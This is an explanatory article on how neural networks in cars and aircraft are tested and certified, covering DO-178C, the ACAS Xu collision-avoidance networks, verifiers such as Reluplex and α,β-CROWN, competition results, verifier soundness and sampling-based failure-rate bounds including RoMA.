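# Testing and certifying neural networks in vehicles and aircraft: case-by-case checks and general specifications

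## What must be shown before a neural network may control a car or a drone?

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Carmakers use them to find pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings in camera images. Aircraft engineers have tried them for spotting debris on runways, steering along a taxiway, landing by camera and advising a pilot how to avoid a collision. Before an aircraft with such a component may enter service, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must certify the aircraft, which means formally finding that it meets the rules for its use. The certification process for conventional software is long but familiar. It assumes that an engineer can name the requirement that any piece of the program serves, and this assumption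 fails for neural networks.

### A function fitted to data

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the distance and speed of a nearby aircraft; the output might be a score for each action the vehicle could take. Between the two lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by its own set of numbers, the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. In the networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined in *Reluplex* (2017), that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

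ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. A training program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished network is a function that fits the examples. Its makers expect it to generalise, that is, to behave correctly on inputs that were not in the training examples, but training does not guarantee this, and very slight changes to an input can sometimes cause a wrong output.

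### How ordinary flight software wins approval

An aircraft maker first lists how each function could stop working or malfunction, then grades the consequences by severity. More severe consequences must be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the scale below, and the last column gives the matching level in the software standard DO-178C.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
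|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

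The figure of 10⁻⁹, one failure in a billion flight hours, comes from a rough calculation that the FAA describes in an appendix. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred different catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. In addition, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

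According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation requires automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The UN Secretary-General received the draft in July 2026, and under the notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless objections arrive within six months.

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in a requirement, a design or a line of code. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex functions, so it lets the applicant rely on "development assurance", a disciplined way of working that is meant to keep mistakes out and that grows stricter with the severity of the possible failure. For software, this usually means following DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA issued in 2011. It is not law, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using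 EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's matching *AMC 20-115D* (2017) both describe it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one.

An aircraft's software might be required to sound a warning when the aircraft sinks below a set height with its landing gear up. Under DO-178C, the developer breaks this requirement down into detailed ones and links each to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. Every line of code must also be linked back to a requirement. As Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), this shows that the code fulfils each requirement and contains nothing extra. The developer then measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If no test ran a line, a test or requirement may be missing, or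 the program may do something nobody intended.

### Why the method breaks down

If the warning is replaced with a network that looks for the runway in a camera image, the source code is short. It multiplies, adds, applies ReLU and repeats. How well the network detects runways depends on its weights, which may number in the millions, and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. Durand and colleagues point out that the training data would have to enter the chain too, since the weights come from the data and not from physics or a written requirement.

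Structural coverage is uninformative for a related reason. A neural network's code has hardly any branches, so almost any input runs all of it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a case in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. A developer could meet the formal objective this way and learn almost nothing about the network.

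This difficulty does not arise at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. The objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at that level, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can already meet all the other objectives. The difficulty remains for a network that keeps aircraft apart.

Tracing also requires that somebody has written the requirement down. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify a component completely and then verify each refinement against that specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People can give rules that cover part of the category, but they also need examples, which is a good reason to use machine learning for the task. The examples cannot also serve as the specification, because a training set covers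 a finite number of cases, whereas a specification, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes, covers a potentially infinite set. A good fit to the training set does not verify the network either, because training aims to produce that fit. Salay and colleagues recommend partial specification. For example, if every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, engineers can use that fact to reject some false detections.

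Gaps in the definition have practical consequences. After an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, US investigators found that the system's design included no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). Radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports a simulation study in which a pedestrian detector systematically missed children and, in 50% fog, also detected some adults late. The fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, too few to estimate rates reliably. Still, the results show how much the phrase "recognise pedestrians" leaves unspecified, including people's size, their clothing and the weather.

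### Testing, proof and the terms they need

Testing means running a system on some inputs and looking at the outputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a requirement holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a toy network with one input x and two ReLU units computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the requirement is that the output always equals x. A tester could try a thousand values and find no exception, but that would leave all other values unchecked. A proof covers every number in two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second term is zero and the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the output is −(−x), which equals x.

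The decision to certify a neural network may draw on both testing and formal verification, along with much else, such as records of how the developer worked. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that testing gives no formal guarantees, while formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle requirements about meaning, which can rarely be written as formulas.

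A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. A property is one checkable requirement within a specification, usually of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". A counterexample is an input in the input set for which the property fails. A single counterexample refutes the property, however rare such inputs may be.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For an autonomous aircraft, Durand and colleagues would have the applicant list locations, weather, times of day and types of runway, along with the proportions in which it expects to meet them. These proportions define a distribution, and the failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from it makes the system break its specification. In Durand and colleagues' example, failing to detect the runway counts as a major failure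 and may occur in no more than one approach in ten thousand. A network can therefore have a counterexample and still stay within its allowed failure probability.

Local robustness is a property that engineers can write down even where nobody can define the right answer. It concerns one given input x and requires that small changes to x leave the network's decision alone:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, decision(x′) = decision(x)

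The double bars stand for distance. Katz and colleagues measure it as the largest change in any single input number, so ε limits how much each number may change.

### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on these questions uses a collision-avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to replace the collision alarm that large commercial aircraft carry today. ACAS Xu tracks its own aircraft and an intruder and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

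The designers did not begin with a neural network. They described an encounter as a sequence of states in which each advisory leads to later states with certain probabilities, and had a computer work out a score for every advisory in every state. The result was a lookup table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven quantities that make up a state. Five describe the encounter seen from above:

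- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the drone's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's own
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The other two are the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid changing its advice needlessly, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million states with five scores each, which took more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues judged that older avionics needed something below 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Memory has grown since, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 megabytes for the latest variants of one flight management computer, which is still too little for the reduced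 table.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table. It needed 2.4 megabytes, and its preferred advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of the states. It was also fifty times slower than the table, a serious drawback when the system may have to handle thirty intruders and has one second between advisories. To fix this, they trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of nine values of the time to lost separation and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes only the five encounter quantities as inputs. Because a single small network handles each state, the set runs slightly faster than the table. Together the 45 networks occupy less than 3 megabytes.

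In 10 million simulated encounters, aircraft guided by the final networks came dangerously close to the intruder slightly less often than aircraft guided by the table, with a probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴, but they reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. These rates are per simulated encounter, not per flight hour, so they cannot be used directly in the severity table. Julian and colleagues add that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states, and they suggest formal verification as a remedy. Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, had already proved several properties of a prototype set of 45 such networks. ACAS Xu is an unusually convenient test case because it has only a few inputs, all physical quantities, and the old table gives the right answer at every grid point, while a pedestrian detector has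 neither advantage.

### Two ways to state what is required

Katz and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu networks against two kinds of requirement. One kind is specific to this system, such as the property that the network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The other is local robustness, whose definition does not mention aircraft or turns and so applies equally well to a network that reads road signs.

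Case-by-case checking builds on requirements like the one about the strong right turn. Engineers define the operational design domain, use the hazards to determine which properties must hold or how often the system may fail, and check the particular network against those requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a version for regulators, in which an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, and a sampled test then puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The procedure is reusable, but each certificate covers only one system. The argument for checking case by case is that harm depends on circumstances. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. Engineers must repeat the work, however, because a new task needs new properties and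 a retrained network needs a new check.

The other approach is to state properties once for a whole class of systems, such as all image classifiers or all vehicles on public roads. Manufacturers could then reuse methods and evidence, authorities could compare products on the same terms, and nobody could tailor the requirement to fit an existing product. But properties that apply to so many uses may demand too little. For example, a network that answered "clear of conflict" to every input would be perfectly robust at every point but useless. General properties may also need numbers that depend on the application. Katz and colleagues expect acceptable values of ε to differ between inputs, so engineers would have to set them individually.

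## What can be proved about one particular network?

A verifier is a program that takes a finished network and one property, such as the ACAS Xu requirement about the strong right turn, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the stated set. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if time runs out.

### Turning a property into a search

The verifier first has to write the network as a list of conditions. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, turns each weighted sum into an equation and each ReLU unit, with input a and output b, into two conditional statements:

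if a > 0, then b = a

if a ≤ 0, then b = 0

The verifier adds the limits on the input to this list, along with the negation of the output requirement. If the output must never exceed 1.5, the verifier adds "the output is greater than 1.5". Any numbers that satisfy the whole list describe a counterexample, including the input that causes it. If no numbers satisfy the list, the property holds. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a function returns its input unchanged, the inputs run from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output must be at least 1. The property is false because the input 0.99 is within the limits and gives an output below 1.

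Standard software can quickly solve large systems of linear equations and inequalities, but the ReLU conditions make the problem hard. Each condition has two cases, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

### Bounding the output

A verifier can often avoid the cases by calculating limits that the output cannot pass. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

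y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because the network computes the size of x without its sign.

The crudest method, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. Both ReLU units receive an input between −1 and 1, so each outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum can't actually reach 2, because the first unit outputs 1 only when x is 1 and the second only when x is −1. Interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies between units, and in a deep network the bounds can get looser with every layer.

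Linear bounds do keep a record. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5

Using this line for both units, with z = x and then z = −x, gives

y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) + (−0.5x + 0.5) = 1

The x cancels out, and the bound equals the true maximum. Carrying lines like these through all the layers is called bound propagation. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). If the bounds show that the input never changes sign, the unit either always passes its input on or always outputs zero.

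A verifier also needs a line below the ReLU, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. For the earlier toy network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), an upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on ReLU(−x). When x is between −1 and 1, the resulting upper bound is 1 + α. A slope of 0 gives the true maximum of 1, while a slope of 1 gives a looser bound of 2. Leading verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

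### Splitting the undecided units

Sometimes no choice of lines is good enough. The function

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best lines give an upper bound of 0.75, which cannot prove that y stays below 0.6. So the verifier splits the problem at the point where the first unit switches on. If x is at most 0, both units put out zero and so does the network. If x is at least 0, the first unit puts out exactly x, and the second unit's input now ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5. A lower line with slope 0.5 then gives

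y ≤ x − 2 × 0.5 × (x − 0.5) = 0.5

Both halves satisfy the property, so the whole range does. The second unit did not need to be split, because splitting the first had tightened the second's bounds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output and, if the bound is too loose to prove the property, splits a unit or the input range and bounds each part again. It discards a part once it has proved the property there. Many verifiers also try likely inputs in search of a counterexample, since one is enough to show that the property fails. A difficult query (one property to be checked on one network) can need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

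### Reluplex and the worst case

Before Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting it five times. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others.

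Katz and colleagues tried eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks with a limit of four hours. Two of the four general-purpose logic solvers they tested solved none, and the other two solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

They then wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. The networks give each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Under Property 3, if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The formal version applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at roughly 1,000 feet per second. Under Property 2, if the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score.

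Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove property 3 for all 42 networks they tested it on, in a total of about eight hours. Other queries took far longer. Together, all the runs that finished used about ten days of computing, and another five queries timed out.

They also used Reluplex to test local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every change of up to 0.1 in each input number. At the other two, it stayed the same for changes of up to 0.025 but not for changes of up to 0.05. The tests took between one second and four hours, and generally took longer when larger changes were allowed.

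Faster programs could improve these figures, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no known algorithm finds a solution quickly in every case. The checking half of the proof is simple, since one only has to run the network on the proposed counterexample. The other half turns a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause in a list true, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

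1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of a clause is true and 0 otherwise. A further layer adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true. Additional ReLU units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The theorem describes the worst case, so the networks engineers build may be easier to verify. The ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier than the first results suggested.

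### ACAS Xu in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where every tool gets the same queries and hardware of equal cost. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and scored nothing for a timeout.

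The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 queries, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled every query within the 116-second limit, proving the property in 139 queries and refuting it in 47. The table compares the times for properties 5 to 10. Ladner and colleagues number the queries without naming the properties, so matching queries to properties assumes that they kept the original order.

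| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 seconds |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out | Refuted in 1.5 seconds |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1.3 seconds |
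| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 4.8 seconds |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": clear of conflict | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 4.6 seconds |

Part of the gain comes from hardware, since the three leading tools ran on graphics processors, and the rest comes from better methods. α,β-CROWN won overall, as it had the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a way of including each split when computing the bounds.

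Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, against the winner's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote the code from their instructions. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the competition's main track, with no wrong answers.

Rerunning all the ACAS Xu proofs after retraining now takes only minutes of computing. People do most of the remaining work, writing the properties and deciding what to do about the ones that fail.

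### What a refuted property means

A counterexample shows that the network does not satisfy the written property, but either one may be wrong. If the competition queries follow the original order, 39 of the 47 refutations concern property 2. Katz and colleagues had already found this property false for 35 networks and judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so when that advisory was a turn, they may score "clear of conflict" worst even if the intruder is far away. This does not explain five of the 39 refutations, which are for networks whose previous advisory was already "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues left those networks out when they tested this property.

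Properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, account for three refutations each. All six occur in three networks that handle encounters in which the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute. Katz and colleagues had excluded these networks, and "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice there. The competition applied the properties to all 45 networks, so these refutations probably result from using the properties outside their proper range.

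The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real defect, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. The refutation of property 7 means that one network sometimes prefers a strong turn even when the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. Such a turn would be unnecessary, though not in itself a collision.

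Liu, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that a counterexample matters for certification only if it lies within the operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed to operate in. Engineers commonly describe this domain by the range of each input in the training data, as if the inputs varied independently, but sensor readings are often strongly correlated. Air pressure falls with altitude, for instance, yet a box built from separate ranges includes high pressure at high altitude, and the verifier may report a counterexample there. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. Leading verifiers can handle it directly. The hull fits the data more closely, but it can leave out rare conditions that the training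 data missed, and the proof would then not cover them.

A proof about single advisories does not show that the drone avoids a collision, because each advisory changes the next encounter state.

### Larger networks and smaller claims

ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. A camera network has thousands of inputs. Nobody can define a pedestrian pixel by pixel, so in most of the competition's image benchmarks the property to check is local robustness around particular pictures. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on seven benchmarks.

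| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom indoor camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
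| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first row is the closest to industrial practice. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that use sensor data to estimate how long a part such as a bearing will last. Some of the properties require robustness, some require the estimate to move in the right direction when the sensor readings shift, and some require it to stay within a given range under stated conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 queries. These networks help with maintenance, where mistakes matter less than in steering, but the properties have an engineering meaning.

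VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 properties, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. However, some of those properties allow only one pixel of the image to change, and even a very large network can be easy to analyse when the set of inputs is small enough.

MetaRoom looks more relevant to vehicles because it requires a network to name the object in a picture while the camera shifts or turns slightly. The verifiers proved 93 of the 100 properties, but only for movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A camera on a moving car shakes far more than that, and extending the proofs to larger movements would take new work.

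The YOLO benchmark is named after a family of object detectors that find and label several things in one picture. To make the task manageable, its makers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object after a small change to the image. A proof for the reduced model does not apply to the full-sized detector.

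Transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision systems, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers and work on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They classify about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The queries allow each pixel value to change by 1/255 of its full range, too little for a person to notice. The benchmark leaves out images for which a simple method gives a proof or an attack finds a counterexample, so its queries are harder than average. Even so, 77 queries went unanswered on these small networks, which suggests that verifying transformers of practical size is still far off.

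One response is to train networks so that proofs become easier. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way. α,β-CROWN was given 10,000 robustness queries on each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000, or about 5%. On the worst of the six, it failed to finish 14%. That network classified 85% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 60% to be both correct and robust, so a quarter of the images were classified correctly but without a guarantee. When the permitted change was four times larger, two other networks reached only 57% accuracy, with a proof for about 35% of the images. Here training for provability comes with a loss of ordinary accuracy, which a vehicle also needs. The 60 queries in the table were chosen from this set to be hard.

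Of the networks in the table, the traffic-sign networks perform the task closest to a road vehicle's own. Their weights are limited to −1 and +1, which suits the small computers in cars, and the best of them recognises 96% of the German signs in its test set. The benchmark tests three images for each of three networks at five sizes of change, giving 45 properties to check. No tool proved any of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left nine open, and only two other tools produced any answers. A high test score did not reveal these failures because it measures accuracy only on the original images.

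### When the verifier is wrong

A proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the judges marked wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT were among the five tools with none.

A false proof is much more dangerous than a false counterexample. A false counterexample wastes time, but the user can expose the mistake by running the network on it. Agate, for example, printed invalid counterexamples because of a late programming bug, which its developer has since fixed. A false proof gives the user no input to test, so in the competition it is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the makers of the query already know the answer.

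The tool SobolBox samples many inputs and reports a property as proved if the most extreme outputs it finds stay within the limit. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu it reported 115 properties as proved with no errors, and the scoring treated these like real proofs, but the same method gave two wrong answers on another benchmark. The vision-transformer results also call for caution. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may handle transformers better, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Because the benchmark's makers had removed most images with known counterexamples, a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

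Rounding is a deeper source of error than ordinary bugs. Verifiers are usually designed mathematically for exact real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits. Reluplex is sound with exact arithmetic, but that would have made it at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset part of the calculation if the error was too large. They said this raised confidence but did not guarantee soundness. Reluplex seems to have given one wrong answer. It reported counterexamples to property 2 for 35 of 36 networks. If the order of the queries is a reliable guide, the 2026 tools found counterexamples for only 34 of the 36 and proved the property for the other two.

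The network itself also runs on rounded numbers. As Albarghouthi notes, a network that is robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust when a computer runs it. Rounding also affects counterexamples, because an input may break a property by so little that the verdict depends on the software running the network. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues tightened their competition's rules for this reason. A counterexample can now show that another tool's proof is false only if it breaks the property exactly in a fixed reference program. One that misses by up to 10⁻⁴ in the output still earns points. This settles disputes within the competition, but an aircraft's computer may round differently from the reference program.

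Benchmarks with known answers can catch false proofs. The networks in one set, SAT ReLU, are built from 3-SAT puzzles, much as in the NP-completeness proof. 50 of the puzzles have solutions and 50 do not. Four tools got all 100 right, and the deliberately simple SuperSimple got 14 wrong. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. If a tool reports a proof for a query with a hidden counterexample, the proof must be wrong. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 queries, while Vibecheck settled 53 without error. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench, and their own tool made its only mistake on it. Passing these tests does not prove that a verifier has no faults.

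Proof certificates approach the problem differently: the verifier must hand over its reasoning with every proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks it. For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with the property that y never exceeds 1.5, a certificate could record the split at zero and a short calculation for each side:

if x ≥ 0, then y = x ≤ 1

if x ≤ 0, then y = −x ≤ 1

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range and that each result contradicts y > 1.5. It does not have to find the split. For a large network, the certificate would list every split, with the sums that rule out a counterexample in each remaining part. The checker can do these sums in exact arithmetic, so the proof does not depend on the verifier's rounded calculations. Such certificates may become very long, because a difficult proof can have many branches.

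Katz and colleagues set externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. The competition still does not require them, and Ladner and colleagues call this requirement a longer-term aim. Certificates would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because users could rely on its proofs without reading its AI-written code. They would still have to trust the checker and make sure that the conditions in the certificate describe the network as it runs in the vehicle.

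## What does a failure rate on sampled inputs establish?

A counterexample shows that a network can fail, but not how often it would fail in use. To estimate the failure rate, a tester draws inputs at random from the conditions in which the system will operate, runs the network on each and counts the failures. Sampling requires no access to the weights and works for networks of any size. The conclusions it supports depend on the number of samples and the distribution they come from.

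### Counting failures

Suppose the network fails with probability p on each input, and the tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If p were ln(1/α)/n or more, this chance would be at most α. A tester who sees no failures can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − α, that

p < ln(1/α)/n

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Durand and colleagues' runway detector would have to find the runway in about 30,000 sampled approaches without a miss to show that it meets its limit of one miss in 10,000. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the test would need about 3 billion samples without a failure. If the runway detector missed once, the bound would become 4.74/n, and it would need about 47,000 approaches to meet its limit.

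The confidence level is how often the procedure would give a true bound if it were repeated many times. A network whose failure probability is exactly at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer who retrains it and tests again gets another chance each time. If twenty successive versions were exactly at the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

The samples must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but they all show the same stretch of road in the same light, so they count as far fewer independent samples.

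### Hoeffding's inequality

Some tests give each input a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any independent values in that range. The true mean exceeds the average of n samples by t or more with a probability of at most

exp(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to α gives the number of samples:

n = ln(1/α)/(2t²)

The table compares the two formulas at 95% confidence, for a tester who sees no failures.

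| Failure probability to be shown | Samples needed by counting | Samples needed by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 150 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples because t is squared. It assumes only that the values lie between 0 and 1, so it must hold even for values that vary as much as coin tosses. Rare failures vary much less, since almost every sample gives the same result, which is why the counting formula needs fewer samples. A computer that checks a million inputs per second would get through 3 billion in 50 minutes, but 1.5 × 10¹⁸ would take more than 47,000 years.

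### RoMA: reading a failure rate off a curve

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, try to manage with far fewer samples. Their method, Robustness Measurement and Assessment, records how close the network comes to failing as well as whether it fails. It examines one image at a time and treats disturbances such as a scratched lens as random changes to the pixels. It has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, typically 1,000, and change every input number at random by at most ε.
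2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it assigns to any wrong label.
3. Use the Anderson-Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values, to check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they do not, rescale them with the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they still fail, stop without an answer.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and from these the share of the bell curve that lies beyond a chosen threshold. This share is the estimated failure probability.

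"Confidence" here means the network's own score for a label, not the confidence level of a statistical test. The Box-Cox transformation replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is 0. Software computes the λ that brings the transformed scores closest to a bell curve.

Levy and Katz demonstrate the method on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They made 10,000 altered copies of one photograph. Across these copies, the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong category followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. They set the threshold at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4.1% of the curve lies above the threshold, so the photograph gets a robustness score of 95.91%.

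The same curve implies that the network misclassified about half of the copies, despite the score of 95.91%. For those copies, a wrong label had a confidence above 0.5, and it must have been the network's answer because the confidences for one image add up to 1. RoMA counts only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.6, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. Without such a warning, the failure probability for this photograph would be about 50% instead of 4%.

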